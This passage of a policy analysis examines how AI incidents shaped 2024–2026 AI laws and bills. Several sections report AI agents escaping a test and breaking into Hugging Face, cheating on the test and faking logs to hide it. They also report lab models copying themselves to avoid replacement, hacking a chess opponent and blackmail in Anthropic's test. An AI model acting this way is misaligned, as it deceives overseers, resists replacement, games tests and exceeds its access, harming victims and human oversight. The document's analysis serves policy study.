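| Mentions of gradual failures | 10 | 15 |
| Gradual failures' share | 20% | 10% |

The number of mentions is the relevant figure for judging crowding out, and it grew by half, although a critic could correctly say that the share halved.

The critic might reply that gradual failures would have received 30 mentions if they had kept their 20 percent share. But if the incident caused the other 100 mentions, those mentions would not have occurred without it, so gradual failures did not lose a fifth of them. The loss would be real only if legislators were going to talk much more about AI anyway, perhaps because more people were using it. Gradual failures might then have received more than 15 mentions without the incident.

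Legislators who hear nine examples of sudden AI failures for every gradual one may still write definitions that fit only the sudden kind.

### A study of hearing transcripts

Research on legislators has not yet answered this question. Leach sorted passages from six Senate hearings by theme but did not count them over time. A larger study could cover every congressional hearing on AI since 2023. It could also include state legislatures, so that its conclusions don't rest on only 10 or 15 mentions a year.

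Two readers who don't know the hypothesis would separately classify each failure as sudden or gradual. They would also record which reference case the speaker cited, how long the discussion lasted and whether anyone asked a follow-up question. If they didn't record follow-up questions, Altman's unanswered remark about critical thinking would count as much as a ten-minute exchange.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes how the MIT AI Risk Initiative scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how well they covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Good coverage of a risk required specific references and at least several sentences. A transcript study could use the same standard.

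The hardest part would be separating the effect of a vivid case from everything else that changed at the same time. Researchers could look at hearings that committees had scheduled before the case became public. If a committee had already planned a hearing on medical AI when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the break-in cannot explain the choice of subject. A sharp drop in questions about whether doctors still check the software, compared with earlier hearings on the same subject, would then suggest that the break-in had crowded them out. The drop would need to appear across many hearings, since a different set of witnesses could explain a drop in a single hearing.

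Researchers could also test the claim by studying what happened after policymakers focused less on catastrophe. Policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, a change that Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomed because resources were limited. If talk of catastrophe had been drawing attention away from gradual failures, policymakers should have spent more time on those failures after the summit.

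Finally, researchers could connect the hearings to the bills. The collection behind the MIT project includes both proposed and enacted federal laws, so researchers could check whether clauses on training or human review were more likely to disappear from drafts after a vivid case. They would also have to read the committee's reasons, since lawmakers sometimes remove a clause because of cost or industry objections.

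## What the AI laws of 2024 and 2025 count as a failure

A law's definitions determine which dangers a company has to report or prevent, while hearing transcripts can show which ones legislators discussed. The main AI texts of 2024 and 2025 define three different failures: a catastrophe involving a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), a chatbot that harms a child, and a model that gives government employees politically slanted answers.

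Many clauses in the texts on children and political slant match well-known reference cases. The frontier laws are less closely tied to the cases officials cited, and bargaining shaped much of their final wording.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The version the legislature passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), tried to prevent "critical harm". The bill counted mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as critical harm. It also counted mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, with limited human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also included "other grave harms"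 of comparable severity.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 a year later. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

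- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended, uses the same definition. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has no minimum number of victims.

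| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | No minimum |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | No minimum |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
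| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published, voluntary to sign |

The words "single incident" may matter more than the numbers. Suppose an Australian agency had used a frontier model to run Robodebt. The unlawful debts were worth more than US$1 billion, but they built up over several years through separate letters, so a company could plausibly argue that no single incident had occurred. It could also argue that the model had not stolen anything or evaded anyone's control, because it was doing what the agency wanted.

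California companies must also report "critical safety incidents", some of which have a much lower threshold. One injury is enough if it results from a loss of control or from unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so a company has to decide for itself whether people lost control of a model or merely failed to supervise it.

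### What California cut in the summer of 2025

An earlier version of SB 53 covered more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as it stood two months before it passed.

| | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm occurs | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A "single incident" |
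| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer | Reportable, except in tests designed to produce deception | Same exception, and the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe |

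The July wording could have covered a harm like Robodebt much more easily, because a "course of conduct" can last for years. The later wording is narrower, but no new case in those two months explains the change.

The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some types of incidents to those that cause actual harm. The opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while Anthropic supported the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

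Lobbying is therefore the best explanation for the overall narrowing, but it doesn't explain why the threshold was lowered from 100 people to 50, which made the law broader. Ease of proof probably also mattered, because a company can tell fairly quickly whether someone has been injured, whereas people can argue for months about whether a model was out of control. The committee doesn't explain why "scheme, or course of conduct" disappeared, so lobbying and ease of proof are both guesses for that phrase.

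The bill's supporters sometimes described it as broader than its text. A press release from Wiener's office gives "loss of model control" as an example of an incident that companies must report, but doesn't mention that, under the enacted law, someone generally has to be hurt first.

### Tobacco, climate research and a computer worm

SB 1047's findings don't refer to any past event. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They warned of dangers ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction.

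SB 53 had a more deliberate set of precedents. After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders to organize a report on how the state should regulate frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) examines the early internet, the tobacco industry and the energy industry. It also gives shorter, more encouraging examples, including seat belts and building codes.

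Their internet case includes an accident that resembles a runaway AI agent. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It kept copying itself, and Morris couldn't stop it. Within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of those computers. He became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the hacking law that followed *WarGames* and the 414s.

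Bommasani and colleagues used the worm to argue that policymakers had responded to individual incidents instead of making the network more secure, even though researchers had known about the underlying weaknesses for years. Convicting Morris left those weaknesses in place. An official could easily use the same case to argue for an off switch. The report is a rare example of official advice that uses a sudden failure to warn against focusing on such failures.

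The other two cases are about companies hiding what they knew. Tobacco companies publicly emphasized doubt that smoking was harmful while their own research confirmed that it was. Energy companies' models from the 1960s to the 1980s accurately predicted global warming, but the companies told the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments need companies to disclose their research and outsiders to check it. They did not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

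Their argument about tobacco can be traced into the law. In its September analysis, the committee compares SB 53's transparency reports with the tobacco companies' secrecy and says the bill would prevent similar concealment. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must now publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage such risks.

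However, cigarettes usually kill people one at a time, after decades of use, and California applied the disclosure requirement it took from that case only to sudden failures. If an AI company discovered that its model was slowly harming millions of users, SB 53 would not require it to disclose this unless the company also foresaw a single incident large enough to count.

Gradual failures came up while officials were preparing SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues list three kinds of AI risk: malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks from widespread use, such as job disruption or reliance on a few models. The committee's analysis repeats all three and warns that persuasive chatbots could damage democratic institutions. The law's findings, however, mention catastrophic risks only from malicious use and malfunctions.

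The committee gave a reason for this focus that doesn't depend on any historical case. The expert report had recommended concentrating on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds to what earlier technologies made possible. According to the committee, designing a pathogen or a large cyberattack once required an expert, while a frontier model might do much of the work itself. This argument explains the clauses on weapons and cyberattacks well, but it is less convincing for evading human control, which a human expert could never do on a model's behalf.

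### From laboratory tests to a clause on deception

The deception clause is the part of SB 53 that best matches recent AI cases. SB 1047 had no such clause, and neither did the RAISE Act when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. The clause was in the July 8 version of SB 53, three weeks after the expert report described growing evidence that models sometimes appear to follow their training while pursuing other goals.

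The committee's September analysis gives several examples from research. In one test, a model that was about to be replaced copied its own code to the computer meant for its successor. In another, a model losing at chess tried to hack its opponent. In Anthropic's blackmail test, researchers told Claude that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The committee also compared AI that follows instructions too literally to the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which floods a workshop because it keeps fetching water.

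The timing suggests that the experiments influenced the clause, probably through the expert report. The broom is much less likely to have mattered, because it doesn't deceive anyone.

The clause would not cover the experiments themselves, because it excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion makes sense, since companies might run fewer tests if they had to report every bad result to the state. The clause doesn't require an injury, so it can apply before a catastrophe. But the deception must show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, so a model that routinely misleads its developer about small things would not count.

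The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed how hard the definitions are to apply. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but nobody was hurt, so any duty to report would probably depend on the deception clause. A lawyer would have to decide whether OpenAI had designed the test to produce deception, and whether faking the logs was evidence of a higher risk of mass harm.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, treats the incident as outside the law. LawAI, which published Maas's survey of AI analogies, finds it "far from clear" whether the laws of California, New York or Illinois required companies to report the incident.

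Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because the bill's list of safety incidents included a model acting other than at a user's request and a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". Neither required an injury, but the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. A failure of "administrative controls" might have included staff no longer carrying out required checks. SB 53 has no equivalent incident type.

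SB 53 does give the state another way to address lapses in checking, because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks even if nothing has gone wrong. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is right, the state could penalize the omission itself. But this depends on what each company chose to promise, and a vague framework is easier to follow. California was still deciding how to implement the law in November 2026 (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*).

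### How New York came to use California's definitions

New York's legislature originally chose different definitions in its June 2025 bill. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. It prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Like SB 1047, it counted a failure of technical or administrative controls as an incident if the failure was evidence of increased risk, even when nobody was hurt.

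Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. In a memo quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after pressure from the technology industry conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

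The amendments, signed on March 27, 2026, replaced New York's definitions with California's. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept its shorter 72-hour deadline and created an oversight office that can write further rules.

The new findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follow California's, but they refer only to "catastrophic risks" where California's mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York adopted the definitions without the examples behind them. The simplest explanation is that companies and the governor preferred one set of rules for both states, so New York's final wording probably wasn't inspired by a particular case. Illinois had also passed a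 frontier AI law by October 2026, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

### Why Europe's code covers more

The EU code explains how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and advocacy groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

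The code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include misalignment with human intentions, deception and resistance to having its goals changed. The definition doesn't require anyone to die or control to be lost in a single incident, so it could include gradual misalignment. Harmful manipulation, which concerns large populations or important decision-makers, could also develop slowly.

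The code also requires companies to report a broader range of incidents than California does. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for other serious harms, including harm to someone's mental health and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. In principle, the last group could include a case in which a model contributed to an agency wrongly accusing thousands of parents.

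This breadth comes from the AI Act, which the experts were applying, rather than from any single accident. The Act already defined systemic risk to include serious negative effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole. But the code still mostly concerns the model and its developer. If employees at a benefits office slowly stop questioning a model's answers, the developer may never find out.

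### Teenage deaths and companion chatbots

The laws on companion chatbots began with the deaths of individual teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company has denied responsibility.

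On September 16, 2025, Garcia, Adam's father Matthew Raine and another mother testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Raine told the senators that a homework helper had "gradually turned itself into a confidant and then a suicide coach". He described a sudden failure, in which the chatbot gave dangerous replies about suicide, and a slower one, in which his son came to rely on it instead of other people.

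State Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243 in January 2025, and the legislature passed it a few days before the parents testified, so it can't have been a response to the hearing. Setzer's death is the more likely influence, because Garcia had already sued and later campaigned for the bill. Newsom signed it in October, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal GUARD Act six weeks after the hearing.

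| Feature of the cases | SB 243 | GUARD Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide | A protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | A crime to knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that encourage suicide |
| Sexual conversations with a child | Measures to prevent explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct | A crime to knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that solicit such conduct |
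| A chatbot that seems human | A notice if a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | A notice at the start and every 30 minutes |
| A chatbot posing as a therapist | No specific duty | A notice that it is not a licensed professional |
| Long periods of use | A reminder to take a break every three hours, for known minors | No specific limit |
| Growing attachment over months | No specific duty | No companion chatbots for minors |

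Most of the features that could appear in a single conversation became duties in at least one of the texts. SB 243 does much less about dependence that develops over many conversations. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for 90 minutes every evening would spend more than 500 hours with it in a year without reaching the three-hour reminder. The law requires companies to warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, but the warning stays the same no matter how long a minor has been using one.

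The original bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to spend more time on the app. Lawmakers removed that requirement, along with a duty to report how often chatbots were the first to bring up suicide. Senator Josh Becker, a coauthor, told TechCrunch that the final version addressed the harms without requiring anything technically impossible or creating pointless paperwork. Some child-safety groups withdrew their support because they considered the bill too weak.

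Setzer's death can't explain why the rule on encouraging use disappeared, because his growing attachment to the chatbot was central to his mother's account. Industry opposition and the difficulty of enforcement explain it better. A regulator can check whether a chatbot displays a crisis hotline more easily than it can decide when an enjoyable product starts to encourage dependence.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or putting engagement ahead of safety. Newsom feared that its restrictions could amount to a ban.

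The GUARD Act would ban minors from using chatbots designed to simulate companionship or other emotional interaction. The ban would cover slow dependence among children without anyone having to prove when it began. But children who use these chatbots safely would lose them too, and adults could still become dependent. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, so the ban might not have applied in his case, although the act's rules about encouraging suicide would have.

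### From altered pictures to "historical accuracy"

President Donald Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, gives three examples in its text. One AI model had changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another had refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but had celebrated those of other groups. A third had answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

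The case of Gemini's images can be traced from the incident to a clause in law. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it produced historically inaccurate images, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people and said it had adjusted the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases where that made no sense.

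The order describes the problem as diversity policies taking priority over accuracy, whereas an engineer might conclude that Google had not tested the adjustment well enough and propose better testing. As a remedy, the order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". One requires models to be truthful and to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The other requires ideological neutrality and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

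The Gemini case probably influenced the wording, because "historical accuracy" closely fits the problem with Gemini's pictures and a general rule against political bias would not have needed that phrase. The case is less likely to have led to the policy itself, because Trump had already called for AI free of "ideological bias" in an order six months earlier.

The order's choice of examples also points to an earlier concern. Two weeks before Trump signed it, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler. The order doesn't mention this case of extreme political content, although it was widely reported and more recent than the examples the order uses. Diversity, equity and inclusion is the only ideology the order names as an example of what models must not favor.

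The resulting rules don't match the scope of the cases exactly. The requirement to be truthful is broader, since it could apply to a model that invents a court ruling with no political content. The ban on intentional bias is narrower than a ban on all bias, because many small training decisions could push a model toward one political side without anyone intending it. It is also unclear whether the rules cover the pictures. The order defines a language model by its ability to produce "natural-language responses", so an agency that bought an image-only program could argue that the principles didn't apply.

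The order covers only what the federal government buys, and leaves the details to contracts. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the principles into those contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. If an agency cancels a contract because a company broke the rules and failed to fix the problem, the company may have to pay for removing the model.

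## The AI agents of 2026 and the bills that followed

California's legislators had only laboratory tests as evidence when they wrote a clause about AI deception in 2025. In July 2026 a test at OpenAI ended in a break-in at another company, and within days members of Congress were citing it as a real case. They disagreed about what it showed, and some of the remedies they linked to the break-in predated it.

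### A test that ended in a break-in

According to OpenAI, it was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and it left off some of the protections it uses in its products to see the most they could do. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. They got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face found that they had reached some internal data but saw no evidence of changes to its public models, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports.

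Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

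OpenAI had an early chance to step in on June 27, when a monitoring tool warned it about suspicious activity among the agents and the on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Many of the key events leading to the break-in took place between July 7 and July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, although the company's first statement had said that its security team discovered unusual activity.

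The break-in was a sudden failure with a known victim, while the concealment was a failure of oversight, because the agents hid what they were doing and the people who received a warning let them continue. The concealment lasted only days or weeks, and one bad decision by on-call staff does not prove a long decline. But it shows how oversight could erode at an AI company if models get better at hiding their actions while employees get used to warnings after which nothing bad seems to happen.

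Most of this information became public because OpenAI chose to release it. Platformer notes that no law required the company to publish so much detail. OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate for six days. It asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, which excluded the warning of June 27.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

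The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would apply to companies that offer a powerful AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off particular users and shut it down entirely. They would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them.

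The text on the U.S. House of Representatives website lists four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

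The examples of lost control include a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its safety restrictions or undermines a monitor. Nobody has to be hurt, and the loss of control doesn't have to happen in a single incident, as harm must under California's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition could therefore cover a model whose goals drifted slowly, which is one form of gradual misalignment. It would not cover the drift of an institution. If an agency used AI to demand false debts, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did without AI, the AI would be behaving as the agency intended.

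After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to limit or shut down the system. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail automatically if the secretary did not answer within five days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. But the federal bill would forgive minor violations that a company corrected within 30 days.

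The table compares the bill with the July case.

| What happened | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Agents hid their actions from OpenAI | Concealment from a monitoring mechanism counts as an incident |
| Agents pursued something outside their task | Pursuing an unintended goal counts as loss of control |
| Agents broke into another company | No specific clause |
| Staff let the test continue after a warning | No duty to act on warnings |
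| OpenAI did not know about the break-in at the time | The reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware |
| The events began in an internal test | Incidents in "structured testing" do not count |

The bill covers the concealment more directly than the break-in, which is the opposite of what critics of vivid cases would expect. Virtualization & Cloud Review describes the bill as covering unauthorized access to sensitive resources, but the bill's text mentions only a system's access to its own weights. The mismatch is probably because the bill was drafted before the break-in became public. The concealment clause more closely resembles the laboratory experiments that had worried California's legislators. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, mentioned tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight.

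The exclusion for testing is a bigger problem. The sponsors said in the announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office that the bill addressed the July incident, but OpenAI could argue that the whole incident was part of a structured test. The government could reply that the agents had left the test environment. The bill says that red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) must take place in a "controlled environment", but it doesn't define "other structured testing". The bill might also not cover OpenAI's prototype, because it applies only to companies that make the technology available to others.

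The announcement gave a second reference case that matches the bill more closely. The sponsors said the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. The bill's emergency powers would give the government a more direct way to shut down such models.

### A switch that nobody uses

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on June 27 but decided they didn't need to, so a legal duty to be able to shut the agents down would not have changed the outcome. The bill doesn't specify how many people should monitor a system, what training they need or when they must investigate a warning. A company that checked less would also learn of fewer incidents, so it would have fewer to report.

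A shutdown also becomes harder to order as more people depend on a system. The bill partly accounts for this by requiring the secretary to consider whether shutdown measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether a user could switch to a backup or an older version. But it would not require a hospital to keep employees who could work without the AI. After a few years of growing dependence, the government might be afraid to shut down a system even if it had the power to.

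### Different remedies for the same break-in

Other members of Congress used the break-in to support quite different proposals, much as Birkland's account of focusing events would predict. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler wanted federal standards to help companies identify the agents on their networks and find out who was behind them. Their bill would make the standards voluntary for most organizations but push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

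That proposal is one of the remedies that fit the case most closely. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. A company in the same situation would want to know whose agents had broken in. The bill also came after the break-in, so its sponsors could have taken the idea from the incident.

In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell mentioned the break-in, then warned that AI could help design new pathogens, and went on to discuss federal testing of AI. A break-in at a software company is weak evidence about biological risks, but it can make other dangers from advanced models seem more believable.

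Six House members proposed independent security audits the same day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Audits were also an older idea, though the July case may have helped them gain support. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, published before the break-in became public, describes a proposal for auditors licensed by a center in the Commerce Department and quotes an objection to its "aggressive auditing regime".

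### Hawley's argument for liability

On September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley chaired a hearing on the break-in and other agent incidents. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists the witnesses, who included Painter, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University. Altman declined to attend. Hawley had already opened an investigation with 16 questions for OpenAI and called its decision to keep testing reckless, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

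Hawley's main argument was "if you break it, you pay for it." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) gives the examples of a product that crashes a hospital emergency room and one that shuts down a bank. Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Edward Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that this led to a bill with Senator Chris Murphy that would impose civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents.

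Existing criminal law is poorly suited to break-ins by AI agents. Ohm told the senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the break-in would make them read like an indictment. But the federal hacking law, which Congress wrote in the 1980s with human intruders in mind, requires prosecutors to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not pursue such a charge under the current law.

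Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, partly disagreed. Kajunju argued that after several incidents, companies can no longer claim they didn't know their agents might hack someone. Both lawyers spoke to Derek Johnson for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). Kajunju's point seems stronger as an argument about negligence, because a company may know that its agents sometimes break into computers without knowing about a particular break-in while it is happening.

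The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not ask for money. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

Hawley's recklessness standard could reach further than the hospital and bank examples. To decide whether OpenAI had been reckless, a court might examine the June 27 warning, how the company had handled earlier warnings, and whether employees had enough time to investigate them. Evidence that checking had gradually declined could then be used in a case about a sudden failure.

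Ohm proposed strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, for serious physical injuries, deaths and damage to critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside the company. But nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the proposal would probably not have applied there. Under either approach, someone generally has to be harmed before the law can help.

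### Warning shots and unreadable reasoning

Hobbhahn told the senators, "These are our warning shots." One of the outside investigators used the same phrase on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Calling the incidents warning shots shifts the emphasis from the damage in July, which was limited, to what a stronger system might do later. It also supports remedies that don't depend on damage. Hobbhahn wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees, closer monitoring during training and use, and records of the models' reasoning that people can read.

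The phrase could mislead officials if they expect the next serious failure to look like a bigger break-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, warned in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) that with more capable systems, people "may not notice until it is too late". Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and their written reasoning is becoming harder to use as a check. They are also getting better at hacking, which could help them hide evidence of their actions.

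Kokotajlo also quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who admitted, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and described struggling to keep engaging with the models' explanations throughout the day. This clear, first-hand account of oversight erosion reached the senators because of a break-in.

At least one senator, Ruben Gallego, pursued the subject, asking how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution and called training other models to translate it "very brittle". Altman's 2023 remark about critical thinking had received no such follow-up.

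Kokotajlo compared METR's restricted investigation to visiting Jurassic Park after a worker's death without being allowed to ask about other dinosaur escapes. The film is about sudden disasters, but Kokotajlo used it to argue for better access to information, which could help with gradual failures too.

### The China objection

Several senators worried more about falling behind China than about any particular failure mode. Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, saw policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Rick Scott repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life.

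Gallego questioned whether a government that tightly controls the internet would let uncontrolled agents loose in its own economy. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo argued American companies should use less of their computing power to automate AI research, which might also slow China's progress.

The China objection is most convincing against proposals that would considerably slow American companies. It is weaker against requiring incident reports, which would take some employees' time but would not stop a company from building a better model. The objection also applies equally to sudden and gradual failures, so it can't explain why a bill covers one and leaves out the other.

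### Did the break-in displace quieter problems?

Little in the September hearing suggests that the vivid case drove out subtler concerns. Gallego asked about unreadable reasoning, and Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried about unreported incidents. Kurt Gaudette, from the cybersecurity company Dragos, described an attack on a Mexican water utility in which a person had used AI to try thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials, a precaution Los Alamos had neglected in 1983. Gaudette added that many small and midsize American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

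The break-in seemed to influence which gradual failures came up. Witnesses talked a lot about whether AI companies could still understand their own models, since OpenAI's employees were the overseers in the July case. Reports of the hearing contain less about people outside those companies, such as doctors or benefits officials, who can still check a system but no longer bother to. A single hearing can't establish that the break-in crowded out those cases, because a session about rogue agents was unlikely to call a benefits official anyway.

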